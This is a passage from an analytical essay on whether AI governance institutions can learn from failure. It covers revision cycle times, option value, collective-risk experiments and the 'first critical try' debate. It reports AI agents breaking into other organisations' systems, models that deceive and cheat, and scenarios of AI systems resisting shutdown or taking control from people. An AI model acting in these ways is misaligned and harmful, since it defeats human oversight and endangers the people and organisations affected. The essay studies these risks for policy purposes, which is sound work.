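Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to find out which organisations were most at risk of ending. The model estimates how much a feature, such as an organisation's purpose or region, raises or lowers that risk at any given time, holding the other measured features constant. She ran it once with all deaths and once treating organisations that had merged or had a successor as survivors.

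Converted into percentages, her coefficients put the risk of ending for technical and scientific bodies about 40 per cent below that of economic organisations in the first version and 53 per cent below it in the second. The risk for security bodies was 79 per cent higher than for economic organisations in the second version, but not clearly different in the first.

Technical and security bodies also ended differently. Members often replaced a technical body or merged it into another, probably because they still needed the service but could not reform the old organisation. Security bodies tended to end during political upheaval without a replacement, because the upheaval had removed the reason for having them. The League was therefore unusual among security bodies in being replaced, by the UN.

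The First World War allows a smaller comparison of organisations hit by the same shock. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. Those 16 included both security bodies and 6 of the 10 economic ones, but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. On average, the survivors had twice as many members as those that ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that percentages based on such small numbers are hardly reliable, and large membership may partly be a result of success rather than its cause.

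An AI agreement could fall into either group. Companies and governments would benefit from a common format for reporting incidents, and they could replace a clumsy one without much conflict. Limits on training would affect who leads in a technology with military uses. A body that enforced such limits would also be new, might have few members, and would make decisions that benefit some of them more than others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article associates these features with a higher risk of ceasing to exist under stress. If the body collapsed, her data give little reason to expect governments to build a better one soon afterwards.

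### First designs that lasted

The Universal Postal Union is one of the long-lived organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Before it existed, the price of a foreign letter depended on separate treaties between pairs of countries. In 1874, 22 countries agreed to treat their territories as a single area for exchanging mail. The union survived both world wars and is now a UN agency.

Its founders did not get every detail right, and members revise the rules at regular congresses. They have changed how countries pay one another for delivering foreign mail. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave, complaining that low rates for small parcels favoured senders in countries such as China. Members called an extraordinary congress and agreed on new rates in September 2019, so the United States stayed. Settling the dispute took less than a year and did not require the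 organisation to collapse first.

The Antarctic Treaty is a more demanding example because it deals with security. Twelve governments signed it in December 1959, and it took effect in 1961. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, lets the main parties inspect one another's stations, and sets aside the dispute over who owns the land. The governments had some practice because their scientists had worked together there during an international research programme in 1957–58. They also knew that in 1948 the United States had made a more ambitious proposal, for several countries to administer the continent jointly, and that most of the other interested countries had refused.

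The Antarctic Treaty also had to be revised later. In 1988 its members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but France and Australia turned against it and it never took effect. In 1991 members agreed on a mining ban, which came into force in 1998. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, so the failed convention and the ten-year delay did little harm.

Both institutions began with designs that were good enough to keep and correct. They also had easier problems to solve than an AI agreement would. Postal services gain when foreign mail arrives, and governments had little to lose by disarming a nearly uninhabited continent. Still, these examples weaken the premise that lasting institutions must begin with a failure. They give more support to the more modest claim that lasting institutions need regular revision.

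### How cycle time adds up

The cycle time, c, has three parts:

c = time to notice + time to agree + time to bring into force

Noticing ends when the people who can propose a change recognise the failure, and agreeing ends when the parties adopt a new rule. In the table below, noticing ends for the League in July 1936, when members lifted their sanctions on Italy. For OpenAI, agreeing ends with the first new rules in August 2026, and the cycle ends with the published revision in November.

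| Revision | Noticing | Agreeing | Bringing into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| League to UN | 5 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| GATT to WTO rulings | Short | About 10 years | 4 years |
| Nuclear inspections | 10 years | 6 years | 7 months, for the first state |
| CFC phase-out | 6 months | 27 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI's internal rules | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 months |

The stage with the longest delay varied between cases. Better inspections might have saved years in Iraq, but they would have saved little time in the 1930s, when governments could read about each invasion in the newspapers.

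The next table shows how many complete revision cycles would fit into the time left before an AI transition makes correction impossible. The ozone parties took about three years to revise their limits after scientists had shown that they were too weak, and the nuclear inspectors' agency took about six to revise its rules after the discovery in Iraq. The NPT's first term lasted 25 years, and the UN began 25 years after the League. The windows of 2 to 24 years are assumptions that span current forecasts, from AI starting to improve itself very soon to human-level AI arriving around the middle of the century.

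| Cycle time | 2-year window | 5-year window | 10-year window | 24-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are optimistic because they assume that the failure starts on the first day. In a ten-year window with a six-year cycle, the parties can correct only failures that start in the first four years. If a failure were equally likely to start at any point in a window of W years, the chance of having time to correct it with a cycle of c years would be 1 − c/W. That is 40 per cent in this example and for a three-year cycle in a five-year window.

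The two-year window is too short for any of these cycles, though four cycles as short as OpenAI's would fit. Under the 24-year assumption, the parties could revise several times at the pace of the ozone treaty or the nuclear inspectors. People who disagree about whether institutions can learn by failing therefore disagree largely about how soon AI will transform the world.

### A century in a decade

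MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing by a factor of at least 25 a year, while the amount humans do grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, which they think likely within two decades, total research effort would begin to grow at closer to the AI rate.

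Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as people make the easy ones and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments and equipment would hold research back. Even in their conservative scenario, where AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade.

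The gap between ten thousand and ten million leaves a lot of room for error, but the argument depends on AI being able to do most of human researchers' work. It also adds up progress across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance enormously while drug trials took almost as long as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, but do not claim to know when it would begin.

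To show why such speed would be a problem, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would produce a bomb and the United States would drop it on Hiroshima within three months. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that those involved would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

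If technological change sped up tenfold, human thought, conversation and learning would not keep pace, and neither would election calendars or legislative sessions, so people would have less time to think relative to events. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A six-year revision would span 60 years' worth of technological change at the old pace. They conclude that institutions could not rely on their usual trial and error.

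### When a lesson goes out of date

A revision helps only if the lesson behind it still applies. Chlorine destroyed ozone in the same way in 1990 as in 1987, so what the Montreal parties knew about the chemistry still applied after the three years they took to agree on a stricter limit. But an AI rule based on one generation of models may not fit the next.

A METR study published on 5 November 2026 gives some outside evidence of how quickly the generations are changing. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that figure. The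 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants.

At double the old rate of progress, a three-year revision would span about six years of progress at the old rate. Across METR's full range, it would span roughly four to nine years. The estimate comes from one company, and METR acknowledges that its index relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious these problems are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

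METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. If the extrapolation is right, even the two-year window is too long.

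Some lessons should last longer than others. OpenAI's assumption that isolation could contain its models during tests became unsafe as the models improved, but the lesson from one team's failure to pass a warning to another applies to almost any model. Rules about who must report a problem and who can stop a test may therefore last for several generations of models, while a rule that names a particular test or safeguard may need replacing within months.

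### What AI could speed up

AI could probably shorten the time it takes to notice a failure. AI systems can already read far more activity logs than a human team, and they could search satellite images or trade records for signs of a hidden plant. But better analysis cannot replace access to the evidence, such as entry to a rival's data centre. Scientists took years to trace illegal CFC-11 partly because few regions had monitoring stations, and inspectors missed Iraq's programme because they did not enter the right buildings.

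AI could also help governments reach agreement by drafting texts and predicting how each option would affect each country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could send AI delegates to share secrets and look for a deal. The delegates would report only the deal and forget the rest. This might help where each side fears that honesty would weaken its position, though both governments would have to trust that the delegates had forgotten. It would have done little for the trade charter of 1948, since American officials knew what other countries wanted but could not get Congress to agree.

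The time needed to bring a rule into force depends mostly on law. If AI had made noticing the problem and agreeing on new limits ten times as fast in the CFC phase-out, those steps would have taken a little over three months instead of 33. The parties would still have waited another eight months for the limits to take effect, so the whole cycle would have taken about 11 months instead of 41. Governments could shorten such a wait without AI by agreeing beforehand that urgent changes apply at once.

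MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe AI systems that could enforce treaties and make promises binding. These systems might remove one obstacle to agreement, and so let the parties complete their first cycle sooner. But such a treaty could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it, and they might lose the chance of a second cycle.

Another way to save time is to adopt a rough rule early and improve it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends this for AI companies' safety commitments because research alone could easily take decades to produce mature rules. He suggests that critics focus less on gaps in the first version than on how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle open questions. But frequent revision alone is a poor measure of learning, because Anthropic could use a revision to drop its promise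 to pause.

### What an extra year or two would buy

The alternative to revising institutions faster is to give them more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

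Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how these problems arise. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and used it well. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

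Two extra years would turn a two-year window into a four-year one, which is long enough for one revision at the ozone treaty's pace only if the failure starts in the first year. With a five-year window, by the earlier arithmetic, the same delay would raise the chance of having time for a three-year cycle from 40 to 57 per cent. Amodei mainly wants the time for technical work, where cycles can be much shorter. A company that corrects its rules in six months could complete four more cycles in two years. Slower progress would also keep each lesson relevant for longer.

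To get this time, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and eventually coordinating with other governments, including China's. He accepts that the steps need not happen in this order. Because passing laws is slow, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The same newspaper reported in November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

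On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws including speed limits on AI self-improvement. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen the wait and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

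In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer almost worthless and wants development to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six of the waits that Amodei recommends would add up to 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two he asked for. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, and competitors need not wait at all.

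Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, without waiting for a new incident. It says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that even a short delay can help with repairs a company can make alone. But OpenAI took more than six weeks to connect the warning signs in its own tests to the breach.

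## When the first failure cannot be undone

Extra time and faster revision help only if the parties can try again after their first serious failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that they would get no second chance with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. His argument is about alignment, and only part of it applies to agreements between states or companies.

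### One critical try

Yudkowsky restated the argument in a 2026 essay. Developers can build, test and repair weak AI systems as often as they like, but if they keep going, they will eventually run a system that could kill everyone if it tried. If they have misjudged how it will behave, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He and others call this the "first critical try". He now suggests "irretrievability" instead, because he thinks people keep misreading phrases like "one shot".

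His examples come from spaceflight and war. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982. They had designed it to accept updates because nobody could go there to repair it. This update was meant to protect the battery but overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so the engineers could not correct their error. An institution could fail in the same way if its first mistake gave one member enough power to ignore the review clause.

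NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but its ground tests had not reproduced the long flight.

Yudkowsky also describes how France fortified its borders in the 1930s using the lessons of the First World War. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to slow an invader long enough for them to bring up troops, but in 1940 the German army got through too quickly. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again the next day, but the country had only one chance to stop the invasion. A project can therefore allow many small failures and still have only one chance to succeed overall.

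### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful before it. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and from trial and error. Another researcher, Sam Marks, added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study deception.

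Yudkowsky answers that he doubts earlier systems teach enough, but never said they teach nothing. If a system had 20 faults, any one of which could be fatal, and earlier trials revealed 95 per cent of them, researchers would have learned a lot but still missed one.

He expects the lessons to fall short because researchers can experiment safely only on systems that are too weak to take over, and a system that reasons well may know that it is too weak. Similarly, lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing.

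The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes whether a critical try exists from how likely it is to fail. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but few people worry about it because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at difficult projects, such as the moon landing, on the first attempt by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The argument for alarm therefore needs two more premises, that failure is reasonably likely and that safer practice is not similar enough. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry depends on the second premise, which he does not try to settle.

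The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems when the agents were still weak enough to stop, so researchers did get early failures to study, as Marks had predicted. But OpenAI's first repairs did not prevent a second incident. Neither company has had to correct a system that could have prevented the correction, so the incidents don't show how well the lessons would apply to such a system.

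Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He defines it by the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tries. This ability might belong to a single system or to a group of systems that can coordinate. Many systems might also disempower people by seeking power separately, at around the same time or over a long period.

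He thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. A group of systems would be harder to stop, since people would probably rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain others. Separate attempts spread over a long period would leave more time to notice and correct each one. Coordination between states and companies could affect all of these. For example, an agreement that stopped any one developer from getting far ahead might prevent a situation where everything depends on one system's intentions.

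### What would be final between states or companies

A failed negotiation is rarely a critical try, since governments can usually meet again. One reply to Yudkowsky's essay uses an asteroid heading for Earth to show the difference between having a deadline and having only one try. If people can send several missions to deflect the asteroid, they have a time limit, and the number of attempts depends on how fast they work. If they instead build a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives, when it is too late to build another.

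Most coordination on AI resembles the missions. Governments can find out that companies are not reporting incidents, or that inspectors cannot get into a data centre, while there is still time to change the rules. An untested agreement to shut down AI systems in an emergency would be more like the shield.

| Failure | Could the parties try again? |
|---|---|
| Talks end without agreement | Yes, if enough time remains |
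| Companies ignore a voluntary accord | Yes, and governments could replace it with a law |
| AI agents break into another company's systems | Yes, if people can stop the agents and repair the damage |
| A company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download | Not for that model, because nobody can recall every copy, but they could change the rules for later ones |
| One state or company gains power that the others cannot resist | Only on the winner's terms |
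| Nuclear powers go to war | Perhaps, from a far worse position |
| AI systems permanently take control from people | No |

Whether a failure is final can also depend on whose failure it is. France fell to Germany in 1940 but recovered because allies outside German control were strong enough to free it four years later. If AI systems took control everywhere, nobody would be left outside their control to help.

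A race between states falls between these cases. The loser might never catch up, but the winner might not see the result as a failure. A government that fears losing may therefore think slowing down is the irreversible mistake, even if its rival thinks continuing is. This disagreement makes it harder for them to agree on how to avoid either failure.

### Acting too late or binding too early

Governments could make a permanent mistake either by failing to coordinate before a catastrophe or by locking in a bad first institution. Measures against one often increase the risk of the other. A treaty with severe penalties and no right to leave might restrain a reckless government, but members would struggle to change its rules if they turned out to be wrong.

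A bad AI institution could do lasting damage. It might ban research that people later needed for defence, or put one government in charge of all advanced chips with no way for the others to remove it. AI systems that enforced the institution's rules automatically could make either mistake permanent.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that would be cheap to correct if they proved mistaken. An AI agreement raises the same difficulty, because governments could shape it most easily before they have built agencies and industries around it, when they also know least about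 what it should require.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, found a way to measure the value of being able to correct a decision, such as whether to build on wild land. If the land is preserved, people can still build later if they learn that building is better. Someone who builds first cannot restore the wilderness. The ability to act on later information has a value of its own, known as option value. An irreversible project should therefore do more than break even on today's estimates, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

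### When waiting is worth the risk

An invented example shows how option value works for a treaty. Two governments can sign a permanent AI treaty now. It has an equal chance of being worth +100 or −100 to them, so its expected value is zero. Alternatively, they can try a provisional rule that is worth 20 and reveals whether the treaty would be good or bad. They then sign a good treaty and walk away from a bad one. The expected value of waiting is:

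20 + (½ × 100) + (½ × 0) = 70

Of this 70, 50 is option value. If the governments learned nothing from the provisional rule, waiting would be worth only 20.

Now suppose that signing at once would prevent a catastrophe, while waiting brings a probability h of one. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 and wipe out the other benefits. Waiting is then better than signing only if:

(1 − h) × 70 − h × 1,000 > 0

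This holds while h is below 70 ÷ 1,070, or about 6.5 per cent. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if h is below |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| The provisional rule gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time | 4.8% |
| The catastrophe costs 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Signing at once still leaves a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe | 11.2% |
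| A bad permanent treaty costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 48.6% |

A permanent treaty is justified only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the danger of locking in a bad rule, however high that risk is. If a bad treaty could do as much harm as the catastrophe, the governments should accept a large risk so they can learn more before committing.

The real choice would be harder than the one in the example. Governments would not know h, and those that put it at 1 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion from those that put it at 10 per cent. A provisional rule might reveal little about a treaty meant for much more capable AI systems. It might also be hard to abandon, as GATT's provisional application for 47 years suggests, and governments would then lose the option they had waited to use.

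### Experiments with one final outcome

Laboratory games show how people behave when a group must reach a target to avoid disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats a well-known version that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

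A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Even at the highest risk, when success was clearly in everyone's interest, only about half the groups reached the target.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups contributed almost enough to reach the target and still faced the disaster. Players could respond to each other's contributions over ten rounds, but they had no second game in which to use what they learned from failing.

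Milinski's players knew the target they had to reach. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment in which some groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe and others did not. Cooperation was almost certain to succeed when players knew this threshold, even if they were unsure how much damage the catastrophe would do, but it collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

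Milinski's game can illustrate why. Suppose the other five players have each paid €20, and the risk of loss after a failure is 90 per cent. If the target is known to be €120, the sixth player keeps €20 by paying a fair share but can expect to keep only €4 by paying nothing. Now suppose the target could be anywhere between €60 and €180 with equal probability, while the size and risk of the loss after a failure stay the same. Paying €20 brings the fund to €120, which is enough half the time, so the player can expect to keep €11. Paying nothing leaves the fund at €100, which is enough a third of the time, so the player can expect to keep €16 and does better by free-riding.

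A small amount of uncertainty need not have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it. Players' behaviour strongly supported the prediction. By a rough calculation, if the target in the example above is known to within about €8 either way and everyone pays enough to meet its highest possible value, nobody gains by paying slightly less.

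These results are discouraging for AI because nobody knows what level of capability would make a failure irreversible. Tests that narrowed the range of possible levels could help governments cooperate as well as giving them technical information. Governments could also agree on a visible limit well below the suspected danger level. Crossing that limit would not itself cause the catastrophe, so they would need penalties to enforce it. Even an uncertain threshold may be better for cooperation than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing no threshold.

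### Experiments with repeated choices

People did much better in an experiment that let them try out institutions and change their minds. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published it in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated it with the same instructions and software, and reported the results in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

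The original experiment had 84 participants in groups of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a project shared with the others in their institution. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members. If all 12 players joined the same institution and contributed everything, each would get back 32 tokens. But each token a player contributed would then return only about 0.13 tokens to that player, so each had a reason to let the others contribute.

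Players then received another 20 tokens. In the institution with sanctions, they could spend some of these to reward or punish others after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the other player. From the second round on, everyone could see the average contributions and profits in both institutions before choosing again.

Many players avoided the sanctions at first, according to the abstract quoted by Giberson (2006), but by the last round 93 per cent had chosen them. These players contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the institution without sanctions, and made an average profit of 51.4 tokens, compared with 41.9. A group that spent nothing on rewards or punishment could earn at most 52 tokens per person, so by then the threat of punishment cost them very little.

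Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Warsaw, 83 per cent chose sanctions in the last round and earned more than the rest, but the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. The effect was weakest in Oxford, where 64 per cent chose sanctions and earned only slightly more than the rest. The replication makes it much less likely that the original result was a fluke, though the pandemic forced the researchers to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi.

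These experiments don't show that repetition alone turns failure into success, because they differed in other ways. Milinski's players had to reach a fixed target, while Gürerk's earned a little more with every contribution and could punish free-riders. Group sizes also differed. A cleaner test would compare the same game played once and played many times. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two Spanish experiments that come closer. Groups faced a possible disaster once a day for 28 days, and failure put only that day's earnings at risk. But the researchers designed them to study how changes in risk affect social norms, not to compare repeated games with single ones.

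Gürerk's game also lacked many of the difficulties an AI agreement would face. Players received 1,000 tokens at the start, so they were unlikely to go bankrupt, and they could change institutions every round at no cost. They could compare both institutions directly, whereas governments cannot observe the same world under two different treaties. Players outside the institution with sanctions could not share its profits or damage its project, but a country outside an AI agreement could benefit from other countries' restraint and undermine the agreement by building a dangerous system of its own.

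In other ways, the experiments may understate governments' chances of cooperating. Diplomats can explain their plans, make side payments and draw on years of dealing with each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results in a collective-risk game when players could communicate how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. The experiments are therefore better evidence about incentives than about how likely real governments are to succeed. They suggest that governments will find it easier to cooperate if they know where the danger lies, and will be more likely to find a good institution if they can recover from trying a bad one.

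### The defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people usually have to discover what is safe by trying things. He thought that regulators who demand proof of safety before allowing a trial prevent people from finding safer methods as well as from making mistakes. Because societies cannot predict most dangers, he wanted them to build up the knowledge and wealth to recover from surprises, a capacity he called resilience.

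His argument is a useful warning against treating every AI failure as irreversible. A complete ban on experiments with capable models would prevent some accidents, but it would also stop researchers from learning how to control those models. Avoiding a technology also has risks, since AI might help prevent a pandemic.

Resilience helps less when one failure can destroy the ability to recover. Wildavsky's method is to keep errors small and learn from each one, so it depends on someone being able to tell which trials could produce a large error. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is partly about whether researchers could tell in time. If they could, they would continue with most experiments and take extreme care with a few. If not, each successful trial might encourage them to run a larger one without showing them that the larger trial was the critical one.

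### Radical optionality

Governments can try to prepare for both kinds of permanent mistake without knowing which is more likely. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI recommend that governments avoid strict AI rules for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what rules it would require.

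Winter and Bullock would start by giving officials better information. Companies would report safety-relevant facts to government and publish less sensitive ones, and employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would also hire more technical experts, test advanced models and help companies protect them from theft. They think most of this would place little burden on companies. They estimate that an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

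This work has to begin early, in their view, because governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a measured response. The proposal answers part of Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can be fairly sure it will need people who understand the technology even if it doesn't yet know which rule it will need.

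Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. They point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but which the governor vetoed. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model it was built on. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the limit, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. The final run is only part of the cost of developing a model, so the comparison makes the limit look more outdated than it was, but a fixed sum would still have become outdated.

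Winter and Bullock also criticise lock-in by deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. They thought Congress was unlikely to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with national ones, since it had passed only 27 laws in 2023. They would let states regulate until the federal government has decided what should replace state laws.

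Under the proposal, a government with more power to regulate AI might use that power too soon, or use it against political opponents. To limit this risk, Winter and Bullock rely on elected bodies to oversee the agencies, and they deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers. These choices reduce the danger of abuse but may leave officials less able to act in a fast-moving crisis.

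Winter and Bullock's approach addresses the risk of adopting binding rules too early better than the risk of acting too late. Delaying strict rules keeps legal choices open, but companies continue to develop AI in the meantime, and some of the results may be impossible to reverse. In the worked example, h would keep rising during the delay. Winter and Bullock accept that governments may need to act once serious dangers appear, but they doubt that restrictions in democracies alone would reduce the long-run risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would probably keep developing AI.

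Slowing the spread of a technology also keeps options open. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) built an economic model in which society gradually learns how harmful a new technology could be. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. This result supports some restraint before the danger is clear, while Winter and Bullock mostly want preparation then. Which approach is better depends partly on whether other countries would show similar restraint.

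Somebody must also decide when to stop preparing and start regulating, as a reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out. In the worked example, the governments learn the answer at a known moment, but real officials would have partial evidence and would face companies lobbying for delay. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met. Such rules settle part of the question in advance, but whoever measures whether the condition has been met might face the same pressure.

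### Separate treatment for extreme risks

Regulators could treat most AI failures as chances to learn while making special arrangements for the worst ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026) recommends a similar approach. The paper proposes adaptive regulation, with regular reviews, as the default for new technologies because regulators begin with little information and the technologies keep changing.

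The paper recommends additional strategies for technologies that might bring an extremely harmful or beneficial outcome, however unlikely. Regulators should first specify that outcome. They could then work through scenarios to make it easier to imagine before it happens. For AI, officials would need to be more specific than a general warning about catastrophe. They would need to describe, for example, how a group of AI agents might spread across many companies' computers, and at what point people could no longer remove them.

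Such planning addresses a weakness of periodic review, which works best when a rule's failures are visible and leave time for another attempt. It could also help governments decide which items in the earlier table need the most caution. They might review an incident-reporting form every few months, but require strong evidence of safety before anyone runs a system that could resist being shut down. Scenarios are still only guesses, and leaders may ignore even those that turn out to be right, as the French high command did when it dismissed war games that suggested Germany might come through the Ardennes.

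Companies and governments may also react to a rule in ways that weaken it. The paper calls these reactive risks and gives circumvention and political backlash as examples. A strict limit on large training runs might lead a company to split its work into smaller ones or move it abroad. Regulators should therefore prepare to cope with harm that their rules fail to prevent. That advice suits a cyberattack or a faulty product, but if nobody could recover from a failure, regulators would have to detect and stop evasion before it led to disaster.

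## Learning without a full-scale failure

Governments and companies that cannot risk a disaster have to learn from something smaller. They can study near misses, rehearse rules in simulations, or let several places try different rules at the same time. Studying near misses raises T in the ratio T/c, because people start learning before the first serious failure. Simulations and parallel trials lower c.

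### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it caused serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned colleagues that operators at other plants could make the same mistake, but the company did not send those plants new instructions.

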